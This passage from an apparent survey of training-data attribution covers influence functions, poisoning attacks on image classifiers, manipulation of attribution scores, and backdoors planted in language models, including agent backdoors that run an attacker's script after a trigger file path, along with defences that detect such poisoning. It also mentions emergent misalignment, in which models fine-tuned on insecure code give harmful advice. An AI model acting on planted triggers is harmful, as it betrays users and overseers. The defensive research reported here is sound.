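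The formula assumes that the change is small. Its derivation also requires a loss smooth enough to have second derivatives, and an average loss that is strictly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training must have reached that point, since otherwise the first equation is false. The dog-and-fish classifier suits the method because Koh and Liang trained only its last layer, which makes the problem convex.

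The Hessian is also too large to write out for many models, because it has one row and one column for each parameter. A model with 7,840 parameters has a Hessian with about 61 million entries, and a model with a million parameters has one with a trillion. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the test gradient by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient. They do this only once for each test image, and scoring each training image then takes one more gradient and a dot product. In the fastest version, which later papers call LiSSA, each step uses a single training example drawn at random.

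### Agreement with retraining

Koh and Liang compared the estimates with leave-one-out retraining, using a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 images of the ten handwritten digits. They picked a misclassified test image, found the 500 training images with the largest estimated effect on its loss, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

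Koh and Liang also tried a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the digits for 500,000 steps. Training had not fully converged, and the average loss curved downwards in some directions. They therefore added a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, a correction called damping, so that the formula treats the loss as curving upwards in every direction. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

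That figure depends on how the network is retrained. Koh and Liang removed an image and continued training the finished network for 30,000 steps instead of restarting from new random weights. The retrained network probably stayed close to the original, which favours a method that assumes small changes in the weights.

Koh and Liang also ran an experiment in which they knew the cause of the model's errors. They trained a logistic regression on data from 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. Inspecting the model's weights did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the feature marking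 a patient as a child.

The influence scores revealed the fault indirectly. For a misclassified child chosen at random, the four remaining training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had returned to hospital were harmful to the correct prediction, and the fourth was helpful. The fault came from the 20 deleted records, which can't appear in a ranking of the remaining patients, so the analyst has to infer from the four high scores that the training data contain too few children.

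### Altered training images that flip predictions

Influence functions can also be used to poison a model. Differentiating the influence formula with respect to a training image's pixels shows how altering each pixel would change the loss on a chosen test image. Koh and Liang used this in a training-data version of the fast gradient sign method. They altered a training image slightly in the direction that raised the test loss, retrained the last layer, and repeated this up to 100 times. The altered image had to match the original once its pixel values were rounded to 8 bits, so a person could not see the difference.

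They attacked each of the 591 correctly classified test images separately, each time starting from the original training data.

| Training images altered, out of 1,800 | Test images with a flipped prediction, out of 591 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 335 (57%) |
| 2 | about 455 (77%) |
| 10 | 590 (all but one) |

A single altered image can change several predictions. Koh and Liang targeted 30 photographs of the first author's dog, and altering one training image flipped the model's predictions for 16 of them. That image contained both a dog and a fish. The model was only 77% confident about it, the lowest confidence for any training image, and the next lowest was 90%. By the rule for logistic regression above, the image already affected the weights more than twice as much as an otherwise similar image at 90% would.

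The alterations changed the features that the last layer receives far more than they changed the pixels. Koh and Liang compared how far an altered image moved with the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. The image moved by less than 1% of that average when both distances were measured in pixels, and by about the full average when both were measured in features. A map of the features might therefore expose an altered image that looks normal as a photograph, which Koh and Liang mention but do not test.

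The attack also has practical limits. Saving an altered image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round the alteration away, so the attacker would have to supply images at higher precision. The attacker also needs to know the network and the other training images. Koh and Liang expect the attack to become harder as the training set grows, and their training set had only 1,800 images.

### Reading a ranked gallery

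Researchers usually display influence scores as a gallery, with the test image next to the training images that have the largest scores. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) shows an example for a handwritten 4 that a neural network misclassified as a 2. Six of the ten most influential training images are 2s that resemble the test image, and their positive scores mark them as harmful. Three others are 4s with negative scores, which means they supported the correct answer. The gallery lets a viewer see at once which shapes the network may have confused.

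Papers use opposite sign conventions for influence scores. Jørgensen and colleagues give harmful images positive scores, as in the formula above, while Koh and Liang reverse the sign in their gallery so that the most helpful images have the highest values. If a gallery doesn't state its convention, readers can easily mistake helpful images for harmful ones, or the reverse.

A gallery of the most influential training images can differ a lot from a gallery of the most similar ones. Koh and Liang compared the dog-and-fish network with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that here judged similarity by raw pixels. Both correctly classified the same photograph of a fish. For the support vector machine, fish images close to the photograph in pixel distance were mostly helpful, close dog images were mostly harmful, and distant images had almost no influence. Pixel distance mattered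 much less for the network. Its two most helpful images showed the same distinctive clownfish markings as the test photograph, and some of the other most helpful images were of dogs. A dog image can presumably help by teaching the network which features do not indicate a fish, but a viewer who expects similar images could mistake its presence in the gallery for an error.

Galleries are easier to evaluate when the researchers know which training images are faulty. Jørgensen and colleagues reduced the digit data to about 5,800 images of 4s and 5,900 of 9s, and relabelled a fifth of the 9s as 4s. For one misclassified test image, the ten most harmful training images all had false labels, and the ten most helpful were all correctly labelled 9s. They also averaged each training image's influence score over all the misclassified test images. A threshold of 0.5 on this average flagged almost 90%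 of the false labels and only 0.4% of the true ones.

The method worked less well on chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues took scans showing pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and relabelled a fifth of them as free of the condition. Their network had 11 million parameters, but they computed the Hessian for only its last layer. In the gallery for one misclassified scan, three of the ten most harmful training images had false labels.

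They consider this better than chance because only 20% of the training labels were false. At that rate, ten scans drawn at random would include at least three false labels about one time in three. The actual share was lower because they falsified only positive labels. If half of the scans were positive, the share would be 10% and the chance would fall to about 7%. One gallery is therefore weak evidence either way. Their comparison across the whole training set is more informative: false labels tended to have higher scores, but overlapped considerably with true ones.

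Even an accurate gallery may show only a small part of what caused a prediction. Ten images out of 60,000 can have the largest influence scores while most of the total influence comes from thousands of others. In the film-review experiments of Yang, Jain and Wallace, flipping a prediction required removing far more training examples, on average, than a gallery would normally show.

### What the scores estimate in a deep network

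When all the layers of a deep network are trained, the assumptions behind the formula no longer hold. The average loss has many low points, and training often stops before it reaches one exactly. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) describes how a small change to the data can lead training to a different low point. A calculation based on the slope and curvature around the original low point cannot predict this change.

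Basu, Pope and Feizi raised this problem in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). According to Li, Li and Chen, that paper's experiments showed that the scores are sensitive to training settings and to how the Hessian is approximated. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* adds that the scores can differ from the results of leave-one-out retraining because of the shape of the loss, the random starting weights and the course of training.

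Bae, Ng and colleagues replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the scores estimate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the effect of retraining. This function describes how the trained network would change if it fitted one example less well while its weights, and its predictions on the training data, stayed close to their current values. Because the network does not restart from random weights, it cannot end up at a distant minimum of the loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* reports that influence scores may still correlate with this quantity where they disagree with retraining.

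Influence scores can still help an analyst understand which training images the finished network's current prediction is most sensitive to. They are less reliable for predicting whether deleting an image and training a new network would avoid the same mistake. Koh and Liang's comparison for their small neural network continued training from the finished weights, so it was closer to testing the finished network's sensitivity than to training a new network. This may partly explain the high correlation.

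*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a researcher defining influence has to choose which aspect of the prediction to measure, what to do to the training example, and how to update the model afterwards. Influence functions usually measure the loss, add a tiny weight to the example and let the model settle at the nearest minimum. Leave-one-out retraining removes the example completely and retrains the model. Two methods that differ in any of these choices can rank the training images differently without either being wrong.

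Whether a training image counts as helpful or harmful can depend on the measurement used. Suppose the correct class has a score of 3.0 and its closest rival 2.8, and extra weight on a training image changes these to 3.5 and 3.6. The image is helpful as measured by the correct class's score, but harmful as measured by the margin, which is the correct class's lead over its closest rival. The margin falls from 0.2 to −0.1, so the model now predicts the rival class.

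Li, Zhao and colleagues tested these effects with a logistic regression on small pictures of clothing, where they could calculate the true answers accurately. Rankings by loss differed significantly from rankings by class score or by margin. The influence-function ranking had almost nothing in common with the ranking from a single training step on each example. Separately, the influence formula introduced approximation error. Its rankings agreed well with the exact rankings for the same question when changes in weight were small, but less well when they were larger.

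These results help interpret the earlier disagreement between influence scores and retraining. The two may measure different things, so a mismatch does not by itself show that the scores are bad approximations. But scores that accurately measure something else are of little use to an analyst who wants to know what retraining would do.

### Newer ways of computing influence

Several newer methods aim to reduce the computation needed for the scores or to make them reflect more faithfully how networks learn. EK-FAC approximates the curvature one layer at a time, using two small matrices instead of one very large one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small ones have a million each. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* argues that EK-FAC is significantly more accurate than LiSSA for large models. But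 the paper's mathematical argument assumes that EK-FAC finds the correct main directions of the curvature and gets only their sizes wrong. A better approximation of the Hessian also brings the scores closer to the influence formula's exact values, but not necessarily closer to the effect of retraining.

TracIn avoids the Hessian by comparing the gradients of a training image and a test image at several points during training and adding up the results, weighted by the size of the training steps. This can reveal an image that mattered early on but has little effect on the finished network. SOURCE, which Bae et al. introduced in 2024, combines the influence formula with a similar reconstruction of the training process. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* reports that SOURCE is more accurate when training has several stages or does not lead to a single best solution.

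Li, Zhao and colleagues compared some of these estimators on a ResNet-18 network that they trained on 45,000 photographs, a fifth of which had false labels. Each estimator ranked the training photographs by how much they harmed the network's predictions on another 5,000 photographs with verified labels. The table gives the share of false labels among the 10% of training photographs that each estimator ranked as most harmful.

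| Estimator | Measured by loss | Measured by class score | Measured by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | 65% | 49% | 78% |
| TracIn | 54% | 83% | 70% |
| Single-step gradient comparison | 51% | 39% | 51% |

Random selection found about 20%, as did methods that only looked for similar images. Loss, the default measurement, was never clearly the best in this table. Switching from loss to class score raised TracIn's result from mediocre to the highest of all, so a comparison based only on loss would have ranked the estimators wrongly for this task.

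The researchers then removed the highest-ranked 10% of images and retrained. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when the ranking used TracIn with the class score, 2.2 points with LiSSA and the margin, and 1.1 points with TracIn and the loss. Removing images at random lowered accuracy. Retraining directly tests whether the selected images harmed the model as a group, but it does not establish that any one of them caused a particular misclassification.

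Li, Li and Chen ran a similar check on a variant of TRAK, which uses a formula like the one for influence functions but compares gradients of the network's output instead of its loss. On handwritten digits, removing the most influential images raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random ones. This shows that the ranking is informative, although random removal is a weak baseline. None of these retraining tests reproduces the close image-by-image agreement that Koh and Liang found for logistic regression.

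### Finding wrong labels and other faulty data

For analysts who have no misclassified test image to start from, Koh and Liang suggested calculating each training example's influence on itself, a measure now called self-influence. It estimates how much worse the model would predict an example if that example were missing from the training data. Mislabeled examples tend to score high because little in the rest of the data supports their labels.

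The idea was tested on 4,147 training emails, with the labels of a random 10% flipped. A simulated person checked the emails in order of self-influence and corrected any false labels. This repaired the data in fewer checks than starting with the emails that had the highest loss or checking them at random.

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, examined whether self-influence and three other summaries of influence could find more kinds of faults. They used TracIn on three image datasets and three tabular datasets. Some training sets contained false labels, while others contained anomalies, which are examples whose features differ from the rest. For example, the researchers inserted pictures of clothing among handwritten digits, and added stripes to some images or changed their brightness.

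Self-influence was the most effective measure for detecting random false labels when they made up more than 10% of the data. None of the four measures could detect the anomalies, possibly because a network can learn to classify an unusual group of images without changing its predictions for other images. Myrtakis and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found anomalies have little effect on a model's performance, so anomalies may have little influence to measure.

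Combining the scores can also hide a fault. One of the four measures adds up a training image's influence on many verified images. If the training image raises the loss on one by 2 and lowers it on another by 2, the total is zero, even though it affected both. Averaging the absolute values avoids this cancellation but does not show whether the training image was helpful or harmful.

The detection test was also somewhat easier than real work, because the researchers knew how many faulty examples they had inserted and set the detection threshold accordingly. An analyst with an unfamiliar dataset would have to choose a threshold without knowing that number.

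Li, Li and Chen report that, in a set of photographs with 10% false labels, checking the 20% of images with the highest self-influence scores found 94.1% of the false labels. That meant checking 10,000 images to find about 4,700 errors, so more than half of these images were correctly labelled. They describe self-influence as a detector of anomalies, but the only anomalies in their experiment were false labels, so it does not contradict the negative result of Myrtakis and colleagues.

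### Certified ranges for the scores

A ranking is not much use if slightly different training data would reorder it. Li, Li and Chen therefore calculate a range for each score, meant to contain every value the score could take if the training data changed by up to a given amount. If the ranges of two training images do not overlap, their order is certified, meaning no change within the limit can reverse it.

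Their first attempt, which measured change by ordinary distance, failed for the TRAK scores of a ResNet-18. The variance of the network's features was about 270,000 times as large in some directions as in others. Like the influence formula, TRAK multiplies by an inverse matrix, which magnifies small changes in the directions where the features vary least. The resulting ranges were so wide that the method certified 0% of the pairs it compared.

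Li, Li and Chen then measured distance relative to how much the features normally vary in each direction. A small movement in a direction with little variation counts as a large change, so the limit excludes many of the changes that had widened the ranges. With this measure, the method certified 68.7% of pairs.

The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the same numerical limit permits different changes under each measure of distance. The improvement comes partly from ruling out changes that an attacker or an accident might still produce. The researchers also trained only the network's final layer, with 5,130 parameters, which avoids the problem of jumps between distant low points. A certificate of this kind covers only the stability of a TRAK score, and a stable score can still be a poor guide to the effects of retraining.

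### Deliberate distortion of the scores

Some proposed uses of influence scores, such as paying data sellers according to their data's influence, give people a reason to falsify the scores. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) found that a dishonest party could train a model that produced the scores it wanted and had similar test accuracy, even though it calculated the scores correctly and didn't change the training data.

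Yadav and colleagues demonstrated this for logistic regression on fixed features from an image network, using three image datasets. In each dataset, they tried to make each of 50 randomly chosen training images the most influential, one at a time. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of the images across the datasets while keeping accuracy within 3 percentage points of the unmanipulated model's. The highest success rate, 94%, came with a 5.4-point drop in accuracy, which an attentive buyer might notice. They also proved that for some training examples no model can produce the desired ranking.

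A second application distorted scores that another party would use to make a model fairer. On standard tables of personal data, again with logistic regression, the distortion changed a measure of the resulting model's fairness by up to 16%. These experiments do not show how easily someone could distort the scores for a deep network whose layers are all trained.

Federated learning has a related risk, where the scores apply to whole participants. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* that one participant could inflate its measured contribution without reducing the shared model's accuracy.

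According to Yadav and colleagues, nobody can detect their form of distortion without access to the training process or its records. A buyer who has the training data could instead train the model independently and recalculate the scores. This is a strong check for logistic regression with a strictly convex loss, because honest training with the same data and settings always leads to the same best weights. The check is weaker for a deep network, since two honest runs can produce different weights and therefore different scores.

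## Language models poisoned with a few hundred documents

A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first pre-train the model on a large collection of text, much of it from the public web. They then fine-tune it on a far smaller set of examples, usually instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it answers requests and refuses harmful ones. An attacker can poison the data at either stage, but pre-training data is easier to reach because anyone can put text on the web.

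A common form of the attack is a backdoor. To plant one in a language model, the attacker writes training documents in which a trigger, such as a rare string of characters, comes just before the behaviour the attacker wants. Ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger, so they are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Earlier studies of poisoning during pre-training measured the attacker's poisoned text as a share of the training data, for example 0.1%. For a large model, even that share is more text than an attacker could practically supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the share is the right measure. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

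### Number of documents against share of the data

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They usually used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

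Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that has learned the backdoor therefore writes gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

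With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the researchers saw no successful attack. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its data was more than 20 times smaller.

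The larger models are trained on more clean text and may also learn more from each example, so comparing model sizes mixes these two effects. The runs with half and double the text separate them, but only over a fourfold range of text. Souly and colleagues tested a much wider range by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

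In the one-feature classifier from the first section, by contrast, clean data dilutes the attack because every point in a class counts toward the same mean. With ten times as many original points, the three points inserted at 7 would move the boundary from 5 to only 5.27, and the point at 6 would stay in class B. In a language model, clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's learned response to it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it directly.

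The researchers also taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Strings that resembled the trigger rarely caused the switch. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of texts that the model processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

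The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. They note that more complex behaviours may need more data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that getting a model to produce gibberish is much simpler than getting it to leak private data, and that the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading models.

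### How the number varies with the behaviour

*SilentCall* (2026) supports the main finding for a more complex behaviour, but with a higher number of poisoned examples. The study fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to make hidden tool calls, which are requests to run an external program, and counted a backdoor as installed if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time. In 161 runs, no backdoor was installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the training data. Success became common at about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range in the Llama experiment.

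Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pre-training survives fine-tuning. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the text. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data in three stages to make them agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's web address.

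One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that contained the word "anthropic". Hu and colleagues gave the finished 4-billion-parameter agent 32 attempts at each request with such a path, and it ran the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of the requests. The figure was 51.9% for the middle-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. All three models had read the same amount of poisoned text, so the larger ones had learned more from it. Another trigger, a rare string of punctuation marks, worked much less well, at 10.5% for the largest model. The success rate per attempt is lower than these figures, since one success in 32 attempts is enough for a request to count.

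The 0.1% share amounts to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates, with only one run each. At 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still ran the command at least occasionally. That is close to the amount of text in the gibberish experiment, but the result is weaker because the attack may have worked only occasionally.

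The study's most effective documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change, rather than showing a conversation in which an agent runs the command. This could make tracing harder, because the documents that caused the behaviour may look nothing like the conversations in which it appears.

### Comparing gradients in very large models

Leave-one-out retraining would do little to find the 250 poisoned documents, because the remaining 249 would almost certainly preserve the backdoor. However, an analyst would not need to find them all, since removing 150 would leave 100, and the attack failed with 100. A method that ranks most of the poisoned documents near the top could therefore be enough to disable this backdoor.

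Most methods for ranking training text compare gradients. Suppose the model takes one small training step, of size s, on an example z. Its parameters move by −s∇L(z), so the loss on some output t changes by approximately

−s × ∇L(t)·∇L(z),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the result of the dot product is large and positive, training on z makes the model more likely to write t. TracIn and influence functions both build on this product.

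The difficulty is the size of the gradients. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one example's gradient takes up about 25 gigabytes, so storing the gradients of 5,000 examples would take about 125 terabytes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe a way to avoid writing out most of these numbers. The bulk of a language model's parameters are in layers that multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights, W. For each token, the gradient of the table is the product of two much shorter lists: a, the layer's inputs, and g, the rate at which the loss rises with each of its outputs. For a text of T tokens, the whole gradient is the sum

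∇W = g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_T a_Tᵀ.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a table of 16.8 million entries. The lists for a text of 100 tokens contain about 819,000 numbers, about a twentieth as many. To compare two texts, the program multiplies a·a′ by g·g′ for every pair of tokens, one from each text, and adds up the results. This gives exactly the same answer as comparing the full tables. For texts longer than 2,048 tokens, the lists for this layer take up more space than the table, so Liu and colleagues' software uses whichever form it estimates will need less computation.

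Further compression loses information. The program can multiply each list by a fixed random matrix that shortens it to 32 numbers, which reduces the table to 32 × 32, or 1,024 entries. These random projections preserve dot products on average but make any single comparison noisier. A method called LoRIF then keeps only the two lists of 32 numbers whose product best approximates the small table, so 64 numbers represent a gradient of 16.8 million.

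Developers can also fine-tune a model with LoRA, a widely used method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one setup for a model with 7 billion parameters, this cuts the size of each example's gradient from 25 gigabytes to 8 megabytes.

### Comparing internal representations

Smaller gradients are not necessarily more informative. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at Singapore Management University tested several gradient methods on fine-tuning data that they had poisoned themselves. They also proposed an alternative, RepT, which compares the model's internal representations of the examples instead of the gradients of its parameters.

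As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a hidden state for each token, which is a list of numbers. For each example, RepT joins two lists from one layer into a signature. The first is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response, which describes how that state would have to change to make the response more likely. The score of a training example is the cosine similarity between its signature and that of the bad output, which measures how closely the two signatures point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude.

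RepT uses the layer where hidden states change most from one layer to the next. If no layer stands out, it uses the last one.

Li and colleagues ran three tests on each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the first, 250 of 5,000 fine-tuning examples contained harmful answers. In the second, 250 of 5,000 contained a backdoor, in which the prompt began with the trigger "TY" and the response included an insult. After fine-tuning, the trigger produced the insult more than 99% of the time. In the third, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a factual error, such as giving the chemical symbol for silver as Na instead of Ag.

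The table gives results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Each figure is the share of a method's top-ranked training examples that were planted, averaged over many bad outputs. DataInf is a faster approximation of influence functions, and LESS compares the directions of gradients instead of their dot products.

| Method | Harmful answers, top 100 | Backdoor, top 100 | Wrong symbol for silver, top 50 |
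|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence functions | 5.6% | 5.3% | 50.5% |
| DataInf | 0.3% | 5.0% | 41.8% |
| TracIn | 11.3% | 6.5% | 53.2% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 8.5% | 22.4% |
| RepT | 99.6% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The gradient methods did little or no better than chance on the backdoor, partly because of the length of the responses. The gradient for an example is an average over all its tokens, and Li and colleagues found that short responses tend to have larger gradients. A dot product therefore tends to give short examples higher scores, whatever their content. LESS avoids this by leaving out the size of the gradients, which probably explains its better result on harmful answers.

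Ignoring size did not help much with the backdoor, where clean and poisoned examples are very similar. In one poisoned example, the prompt asks the model to classify a list of fruit, and the insult appears in the middle of an otherwise ordinary answer. Most tokens in such a response concern the ordinary task, so averaging over them hides the insult's effect. RepT instead uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which can record that the trigger is present, and the gradient at the next token, which reflects how the response should begin. Using both worked better than using either alone, and averaging over all the tokens made RepT less accurate too.

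The result is impressive, but it may reflect similarity more than influence. Every poisoned prompt begins with "TY", as does every prompt used to set off the backdoor, so RepT may succeed because the model represents them similarly. A text search for prompts that begin with "TY" would also have found every poisoned example, but Li and colleagues compared RepT only with gradient methods. They also did not remove the highest-ranked examples and retrain the model. Removing almost all of the poison would surely have disabled this backdoor, but in a dataset with an unknown fault, the most similar examples might not be the ones that caused it.

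RepT can also score individual tokens in a training example, and Li and colleagues show these scores by colouring the text. For a model that gave silver the symbol Na, the darkest colour was on "Na" at the end of a training sentence about Roman coins. This display could help a reader find a single false statement in a long document more quickly.

### Tracing lost safety behaviour

In the RepT tests, the planted examples shared obvious features with the bad outputs. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), by Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, studies a case without such shared features. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. The paper examines whether gradients connect the code to the advice.

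They collected harmful answers from two models that had developed this behaviour, then scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matching examples of secure code by how closely their gradients agreed with those of the harmful answers. For a Mistral model, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For a Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4%. The connection is detectable in both models, but in the Qwen model it is too weak to identify individual examples reliably.

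The researchers then looked for harmful influences in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, computes the 64-number summaries described above for only the last four blocks of layers. This and the use of a small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, let them process the whole dataset in about an hour on eight graphics processors. They scored each example by comparing it with 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples with the highest scores, and trained three other models on the rest.

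The researchers measured safety with an attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is more likely to comply. This is a text version of an adversarial example. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. For the third column, the researchers used a language model to grade every example for safety and removed the worst fifth.

| Model | Full dataset | Language model's choice removed | Gradient method's choice removed |
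|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Reddy and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 22%. In absolute terms, the success rate fell by 7 to 11 percentage points. They trained each version three times, and removing a random fifth of the data worked less well. The models' general abilities remained about the same. Because the researchers removed the examples and retrained the models, the results are good evidence that those examples weakened safety as a group.

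Removing roughly 188,000 examples together does not show which of them were responsible for the loss of safety. Some kinds of text were more common among them, such as error messages from failed programs and arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive but do not claim that they cause the loss. An analyst could test whether error messages matter by removing only the examples that contain them and retraining the model.

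### Auditing a model without its training data

People who use a published model often have no access to its training data. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) propose a method for an auditor who can query both the fine-tuned model and the original model it was made from. They study poisoning in which a whole task acts as the trigger. For example, a model might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks it for a short poem.

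The method first looks for the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most. It gives the original and fine-tuned models the same prompts from 141 candidate tasks and measures how much their next-token predictions differ. For the three tasks with the largest average difference, it then collects 90 responses per task from each model. It reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original model's.

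Sun and colleagues tested this method on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. It identified the correct task for 56 of them. Many of the others had barely learned the behaviour. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses, it identified the correct task for 45. It also raised a false alarm for one of 30 clean models.

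The two 60% thresholds are the same by design, so success on strong attacks partly follows from the definitions. The comparison with the original model is still essential. When the researchers left it out and gave the second step the correct task, that step detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also flagged 96 of 430 checks on clean ones.

The method missed two models that put "Birds" into their verses because the original model also writes about birds. It detected another model from the wrong evidence. That model was trained to mention Central American countries, but the method flagged it because the word "shiny" appeared in 3 of its 10 poisoned responses and in none of the 1,000 clean ones. The model mentioned such a country in 52% of its verses after only ten poisoned examples, so some behaviours can be trained with far fewer than 250.

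The audit also depends on the list of candidate tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. When they used clean data from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, it identified the correct task for at most 2 of 12 models, because harmless fine-tuning had affected other tasks more. Checking ten tasks instead of three raised this to 8 of 12, but generating the responses took more than three times as much computation.

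An audit like this cannot identify training examples, but someone who has the data could search it for the phrase the audit finds. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a benchmark for methods that try to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights alone.

### Exploring the scores in LLM Attributor

Most of these methods produce a long list of scores that an analyst still has to interpret. *LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an interactive display to help with this. It runs in a computational notebook, a document that combines code with its results, and works with models the user has fine-tuned.

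The user first highlights the words to explain in the model's output. A long answer may contain only one doubtful claim, and scores for the whole answer would mix that claim's sources with those of the rest. The display then lists the two training examples that most supported the highlighted words and the two that most opposed them. The user can extend each list to ten and click on an example to read its full text. Keywords from the displayed examples appear beside the lists. A histogram shows the scores of the entire training set, and pointing at a bar reveals which examples it contains.

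A second view compares the model's text with a version the user has edited, for instance by replacing a phrase. It shows the training examples and score distributions for both versions side by side, which can help explain why the model prefers one answer to another.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a Llama 2 model that a developer has fine-tuned on articles about recent disasters. When asked what caused the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii, the model often outputs "directed-energy weapons", a conspiracy theory, and sometimes "dry weather". The developer compares the scores for the two answers. The scores for "dry weather" cluster around zero, and most of the top examples have little to do with the fires. The scores for "directed-energy weapons" tend to be positive, and the top example is a social media post promoting the theory.

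The developer removes the post, adds reliable articles about the fires and fine-tunes the model again. The model then consistently gives the correct cause. This confirms that the data needed fixing but does not show that the post caused the error, because the developer made two changes at once. The new articles might have corrected the answer even if the post had stayed.

In the other scenario, a teacher checks the model's definition of "IPO", a company's first sale of shares to the public. The display shows a fine-tuning example with a matching definition, and the teacher decides to trust the answer. But Llama 2 had probably learned the term in pre-training, and the display covers only the fine-tuning data. The match shows that the fine-tuning data supports the answer, but not where the model learned it.

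Lee and colleagues offer only these two scenarios as evidence for the tool, and neither measures how often users find the real cause of an error. The display also depends on accurate scores, which it gets from a modified version of DataInf. The original DataInf did no better than chance on the backdoor in the table above. Li and colleagues did not test the modification, which takes the median score from several stages of training, so LLM Attributor may do better than that result suggests. Users can also replace the scoring method, and TracIn is already available.

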